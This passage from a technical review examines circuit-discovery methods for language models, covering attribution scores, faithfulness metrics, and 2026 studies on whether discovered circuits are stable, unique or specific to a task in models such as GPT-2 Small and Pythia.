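Zhang, Zhao and colleagues conclude that the useful signal lies in the directions that examples share, rather than in the size of the gradients. But SCA may do better simply because step 2 discards the overall size of each layer's gradients. Magnitude keeps the differences in size between layers, and early layers can have large gradients for reasons unrelated to the task. Dividing each head's magnitude by the total for its layer might recover much of SCA's advantage, but the experiments don't include that control.

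### The missing comparison

These baselines are the only plain weight-gradient scores in the tests above, and they rank heads rather than edges. None of the tests includes the plain weight score. Neither score is among the 13 discovery methods in Seth and colleagues' software library.

One reason is that an edge between two heads has no single weight. But for a whole head, summing gradient-times-weight over the entries of its output matrix gives the 2019 head importance score described earlier, apart from the absolute value. The closest score in MIB is EAP with average values, which also replaces an activation with a fixed reference. Its average CMD is 0.19, compared with 0.08 for EAP with corrupted values, though the test favours the latter.

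We therefore don't know how well weight-gradient scores for individual edges would work in a language model. On the network that performs seven graph algorithms, the weight gradient often beat EAP in a test that zeroed everything outside the circuit. The poor results for heads in GPT-2 Small make a similar success there seem less likely, but they don't rule it out, because they come from scoring heads instead of edges and from a different ablation. They also don't show how much multiplying the gradient by the weight would help.

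## Does a high-scoring circuit identify the model's mechanism?

A faithful circuit can produce a behaviour by itself, but this does not show that the full model uses that circuit to produce it. If the model does, different examples of the task and different reasonable methods should lead to much the same circuit, and removing that circuit should damage this task more than unrelated ones. Several studies from 2026 tested these expectations, with mostly discouraging results. The main reply is that circuits with different edges can still carry out the same computation.

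Overlap again means the number of shared edges divided by the number in either circuit.

### Circuits change with the examples

Some of the variation is sampling noise, which a better score can reduce. For each task, Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 examples from about 10,000, found a circuit from each set, and measured the overlap between each pair of circuits. CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's. This counts in CEAP's favour only because its circuits were also faithful, since a method that always chose the same edges would have high overlap too.

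CEAP doesn't remove the variation that comes from wording. Wu and colleagues searched for a circuit separately for each example of subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 Small. The sentence patterns fell into two groups, with circuits that overlapped substantially within each group and hardly at all between them. The researchers also tested the circuit from one sentence on another. The table gives the probability of verbs in the right form minus that of verbs in the wrong form.

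| Sentence | Full model | Its own circuit | The other sentence's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The senators like to watch television shows and" | 0.353 | 0.336 | 0.257 |
| "The teachers the parent" | 0.120 | 0.072 | −0.224 |

The second sentence needs a singular verb, as in "The teachers the parent likes". With the circuit from the first sentence, the model preferred the wrong form. The two circuits had 712 and 754 edges and an overlap of 0.13. This single pair shows that a circuit found on one sentence can lead the model to prefer the wrong form on another, but not how often this happens.

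Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, because people can phrase the task in countless ways. That may be too pessimistic, since the patterns in this example needed only two groups of circuits. Training sparse models doesn't seem to help. When the task was to close a string with the right quotation mark, circuits for different code patterns had an average overlap of 0.31 in one of Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse models and 0.37 in an ordinary model with a similar loss.

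Faithfulness also varies widely between examples, but Wu and colleagues consider this largely harmless. The formula divides by b − b′, the full model's change in the metric between the corrupted and the clean input, which is close to zero on some examples. Suppose this change is 4 on one example and 0.1 on another, while the circuit's changes are 3.8 and 0.5. The circuit's errors are only 0.2 and 0.4, but its faithfulness scores are 0.95 and 5, which average about 3. Dividing the circuit's total change by the full model's gives 4.3/4.1, or 1.05. Wu and colleagues recommend this method, although errors in opposite directions can then cancel, as they partly do here.

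### Faithful circuits with few edges in common

Even with the examples fixed, a task can have many faithful circuits. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for them in GPT-2 Small. They trained gates on edges as DiscoGP does, but added a penalty for reusing edges from an earlier circuit. On IOI, with zero ablation, they found these two circuits:

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
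|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without the circuit | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The circuits share 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges. On the other tasks, the overlaps were between 5% and 11%, and every circuit was at least 91% accurate.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the model contains several mechanisms for the same task, all active in normal operation. The last row of the table is hard to reconcile with this, because removing circuit A reduces accuracy to about chance even though 1,193 of circuit B's 1,289 edges remain. If B were an independent mechanism, the model should still answer correctly. Either the 96 shared edges are essential, or the edges outside both circuits interfere once A is gone.

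Across 20 runs, the IOI circuits had 929 edges on average, and only 11 edges appeared in all of them. Chen and colleagues call this overlap negligible, but 20 random circuits of that size would almost certainly have no edge common to all 20, and the 11 edges alone give the right answer more than 90% of the time. Requiring an edge to appear in every run is also a strict test, because an edge that appears in 95% of circuits has only a 36% chance of appearing in all 20.

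#### A three-edge circuit

Within those 11 edges, Chen and colleagues found a three-edge circuit with 86.7% accuracy. It runs from the input to the first MLP layer, from there to the value input of head 7 in layer 10 (counting from zero), and from that head to the output. The head's query and key receive no input, so it must attend to all positions equally.

Wang and colleagues had identified this head as one that lowers the logit of the right name. The circuit plausibly succeeds because the head lowers the logit of each name it attends to, and so lowers "John", which occurs twice, more than "Mary". The circuit would then reach the right answer by counting how often each name occurs, whereas the full model uses attention to pick out a particular name.

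Cutting any one of the three edges in the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, so no single edge is necessary. Cutting any two reduced accuracy to about 31%. This is puzzling because the edges form a single chain, so cutting one already breaks it.

When Chen and colleagues excluded all three edges from the search, they found no IOI circuit with more than 80% accuracy. They did find good circuits for each order of the names separately, and therefore argue that even the three edges together are not essential. But a single order is an easier task, because if the right name always comes first, a circuit can copy the first name without detecting which name is repeated.

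#### Other search methods

The problem affects ACDC and EAP as well as DiscoGP. Chen and colleagues changed the order in which ACDC tests the heads within each layer, keeping the threshold fixed. The resulting IOI circuits had 353 edges on average, and 174 edges appeared in every circuit. EAP's circuits changed when only the names in the sentences changed.

Edge Pruning found fairly similar circuits across runs when trained to match the full model's output probabilities, with overlaps of at least 0.34. When it was trained only to prefer the right name, overlaps were as low as 0.06. Fewer circuits therefore seem to satisfy a stricter definition of the behaviour.

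Whether alternative circuits exist may also depend on the model's confidence in its answer. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports tests of every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when confidence was low and less common when it was high.

Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect many faithful circuits. If edges contribute roughly additively to the answer, different sets of edges can have the same total. With contributions of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the sets {1, 4} and {2, 3} both add up to 5 but share no edges. The number of possible sets grows exponentially with the number of edges, so some sets will inevitably have nearly equal totals. This explains why there are many faithful circuits, but it doesn't mean each one is a separate mechanism. In the full model all four edges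 contribute, for a total of 10, so neither pair fully describes how the model reaches its answer.

### Overlap depends on how we measure it

Sheng and Fu show that the same circuits can appear similar or unrelated depending on how we compare them. They compared two versions of their proof-step model, one dense and one with 75% of its weights fixed at zero. For each task, they took the ten highest-scoring heads in each version and measured the overlap. They did the same for groups of edges, formed mainly by layer and component type. The table gives the results for proof steps that both versions predicted correctly.

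| Comparison | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Top ten heads, ties broken by head number | 0.666 |
| Top ten heads, ties broken at random | 0.028 |
| Top ten groups of edges | 0.163 |
| Random groups of edges, weighted by score | 0.155 |

The tie-breaking rule matters because many of the 1,024 heads have the same score. If the same 100 heads tie for first place in both versions, breaking ties by head number selects the same 10 heads both times, a perfect overlap of 1. With random tie-breaking, the two selections would share about one head, an overlap of around 0.05. The high figure in the first row therefore mostly reflects how the heads are numbered.

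Sheng and Fu also scored individual weights with path-integrated weight attribution and added up the scores for each head. This time no heads tied at the cutoff, and the overlap was 0.006, compared with 0.005 for random heads. These low overlaps don't show that one model has several circuits for a task, because the two versions were trained separately and may work differently.

A high overlap also means little without a random baseline. When Sheng and Fu repeated the search on the same model, the top groups of edges had an overlap of 0.78–0.80. But in the sparse version, random selections of the same size had an overlap of 0.75–0.77.

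The type of ablation can also change the answer. In one experiment in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, zero ablation and replacement with values from other inputs led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons.

### Circuits that matter for every task

A circuit can be stable and necessary for a task without being specific to it. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested this on six tasks, including addition, IOI and school science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they kept the 10% of nodes with the highest EAP-IG scores. A task's circuit was the nodes kept for at least half of its examples. They then zeroed each task's circuit and measured accuracy on all six tasks.

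| | Heads and MLP layers | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's nodes that belong to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Circuits made of heads and MLP layers were consistent across examples, but removing another task's circuit reduced performance on a task almost as much as removing the task's own circuit. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP layers. These layers probably do general work that every task needs. They may be part of how the model does addition, but they don't explain what distinguishes addition from other tasks.

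The neuron-level results are more encouraging than the 3.9% figure alone. The recurring neurons typically make up less than 1% of the total, yet removing them harms performance on their own task much more than on others. IOI was an exception, as removing its neurons did not affect accuracy. That fits earlier work, which found that attention heads perform most of the computation for IOI.

These experiments may understate how task-specific edge-level circuits are. Zeroing an MLP layer removes all its edges, so two tasks that use different edges of the same layer will seem to share a circuit. Comparing edge-level circuits would test this, but Li and Subramani studied only nodes.

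Parts of a circuit can be specific to a task even when the whole circuit is not. Li and Subramani removed the components that belonged to one task's circuit and not to another's. When they did this for addition, the model lost 95% of its accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For each of the other five tasks, the supposedly exclusive components were no more important for that task than for the rest.

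Sheng and Fu found a clearer case in their sparse model. Proving "(p and q) or r" combines two simpler skills, so they removed only the nodes that were in its circuit but not in the circuits for those skills. Across five combined tasks, accuracy fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, while accuracy on the simpler tasks stayed above 99%.

The scoring method also affected the circuit more than the task did. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23 at the level of heads and MLP layers, compared with 0.56 for EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks.

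### Can different circuits carry out the same computation?

Makou and colleagues argue that circuits with different edges can implement the same mechanism. In their main task, a model reads five random words, a target word, ten more words, and the first five again, and then has to repeat the target. They varied only how common the words were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They ran ACDC three times for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

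The models at first seemed to use different circuits for rare and common words. Between conditions, the average overlap ranged from 0.76 in the smallest model to 0.37 in the largest. But repeated runs on the same condition had overlaps only 0.01–0.03 higher, so most of the variation had nothing to do with word frequency. Three further tests suggested that the differences had little effect on what the circuits do:

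- **Transfer.** Makou and colleagues started from the edges found in every condition and added those found in only one. The extra edges improved accuracy on the other conditions by 81–97% as much as on their own.
- **A common core.** Edges found in at least three of the five conditions gave nearly the same accuracy as the full circuits in every model except the smallest.
- **Swapped activations.** The researchers copied the residual stream at the final position from a sentence in one frequency band into a run on another. In all but the smallest model, the output changed to the first sentence's target at least 94% of the time.

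One test of whether these methods can detect a real difference used small transformers trained to either copy from the prompt or look up a memorised answer, depending on the prompt's first word. In six networks, separate ablations confirmed that the two rules used different components. Circuits for the two rules had an overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated runs on one rule, and edges specific to one rule didn't help with the other.

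This is good evidence that circuits for the copying task can differ in their edges without differing in function. A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement gave similar results. But the argument doesn't extend to every case of low overlap. Makou and colleagues kept the required computation the same and changed only the words. Wu and colleagues changed the sentence pattern, and a circuit from one sentence reversed the model's preference on another, so the two sentences' circuits are not interchangeable.

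Transfer also compares outputs, and two circuits can produce the same output in different ways. The three-edge IOI circuit may be an example, since it usually gives the right answer but appears to use a different method. The swapped-activation test doesn't settle whether two extracted circuits follow the same steps, because it used the full model instead of the circuits. It shows only that the model represents common and rare words in compatible ways.

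Makou and colleagues accept part of this limitation. Their evidence supports both the explanation that the variation comes from an unstable search and the explanation that several small circuits can do the same job. It doesn't establish that the model has several independent routes. Testing that would require removing the candidate routes separately and together.

We would need to compare what two circuits compute at each stage to show that they share a mechanism. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) makes some progress toward this by distinguishing circuits from their interpretations and defining when two interpretations are equivalent.

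### Comparing scores without a single right circuit

Chen and colleagues object to benchmarks with known circuits because, if a task has several faithful circuits and the reference contains only one, a method that finds another gets little credit even though its circuit works equally well. They also object to MIB's preference for small circuits, because the smallest circuit isn't necessarily the only good explanation.

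The objection is weaker for networks compiled from a program. We know which edges carry out the program in these networks, so a method that finds different edges has missed something about the network's design, even if those edges also work. For an ordinary language model, we have no such program to check against.

But two methods that find different circuits may not both be right. Makou and colleagues also ran EAP-IG on the copying task, using the same number of edges as ACDC.

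| Pythia model | Overlap of repeated ACDC runs | Overlap of ACDC with EAP-IG | Accuracy of ACDC circuits | Accuracy of EAP-IG circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.80 | 0.60 | 42% | 24% |
| 160M | 0.59 | 0.42 | 92% | 15% |
| 410M | 0.45 | 0.32 | 96% | 9% |
| 1B | 0.48 | 0.36 | 93% | 6% |
| 1.4B | 0.39 | 0.28 | 88% | 2% |

In every model, EAP-IG and ACDC circuits overlapped about three quarters as much as circuits from repeated ACDC runs did. Yet EAP-IG's circuits mostly failed, and in the largest model it needed five times as many edges to reach 60% accuracy. Overlap alone could therefore make EAP-IG seem more reliable than it was. The scores may not be the only cause of the failures, since Makou and colleagues point out that top-k selection can leave edges disconnected.

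A faithfulness test can miss such differences if it keeps too much of the network. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of any node that has at least one selected outgoing edge. When Makou and colleagues tested the edges common to all conditions this way, accuracy was 22 to 85 percentage points higher than when they kept only those edges. Comparisons of edge scores therefore need to cut every unselected edge, because otherwise a poorly chosen set of edges can appear faithful.

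Repeated runs help separate a method's instability from a real disagreement with another method. Makou and colleagues recommend doing at least three runs on fresh examples and keeping the edges that appear in most runs. On the copying task, combining runs raised accuracy by about five percentage points but barely changed how well the edges transferred between conditions.
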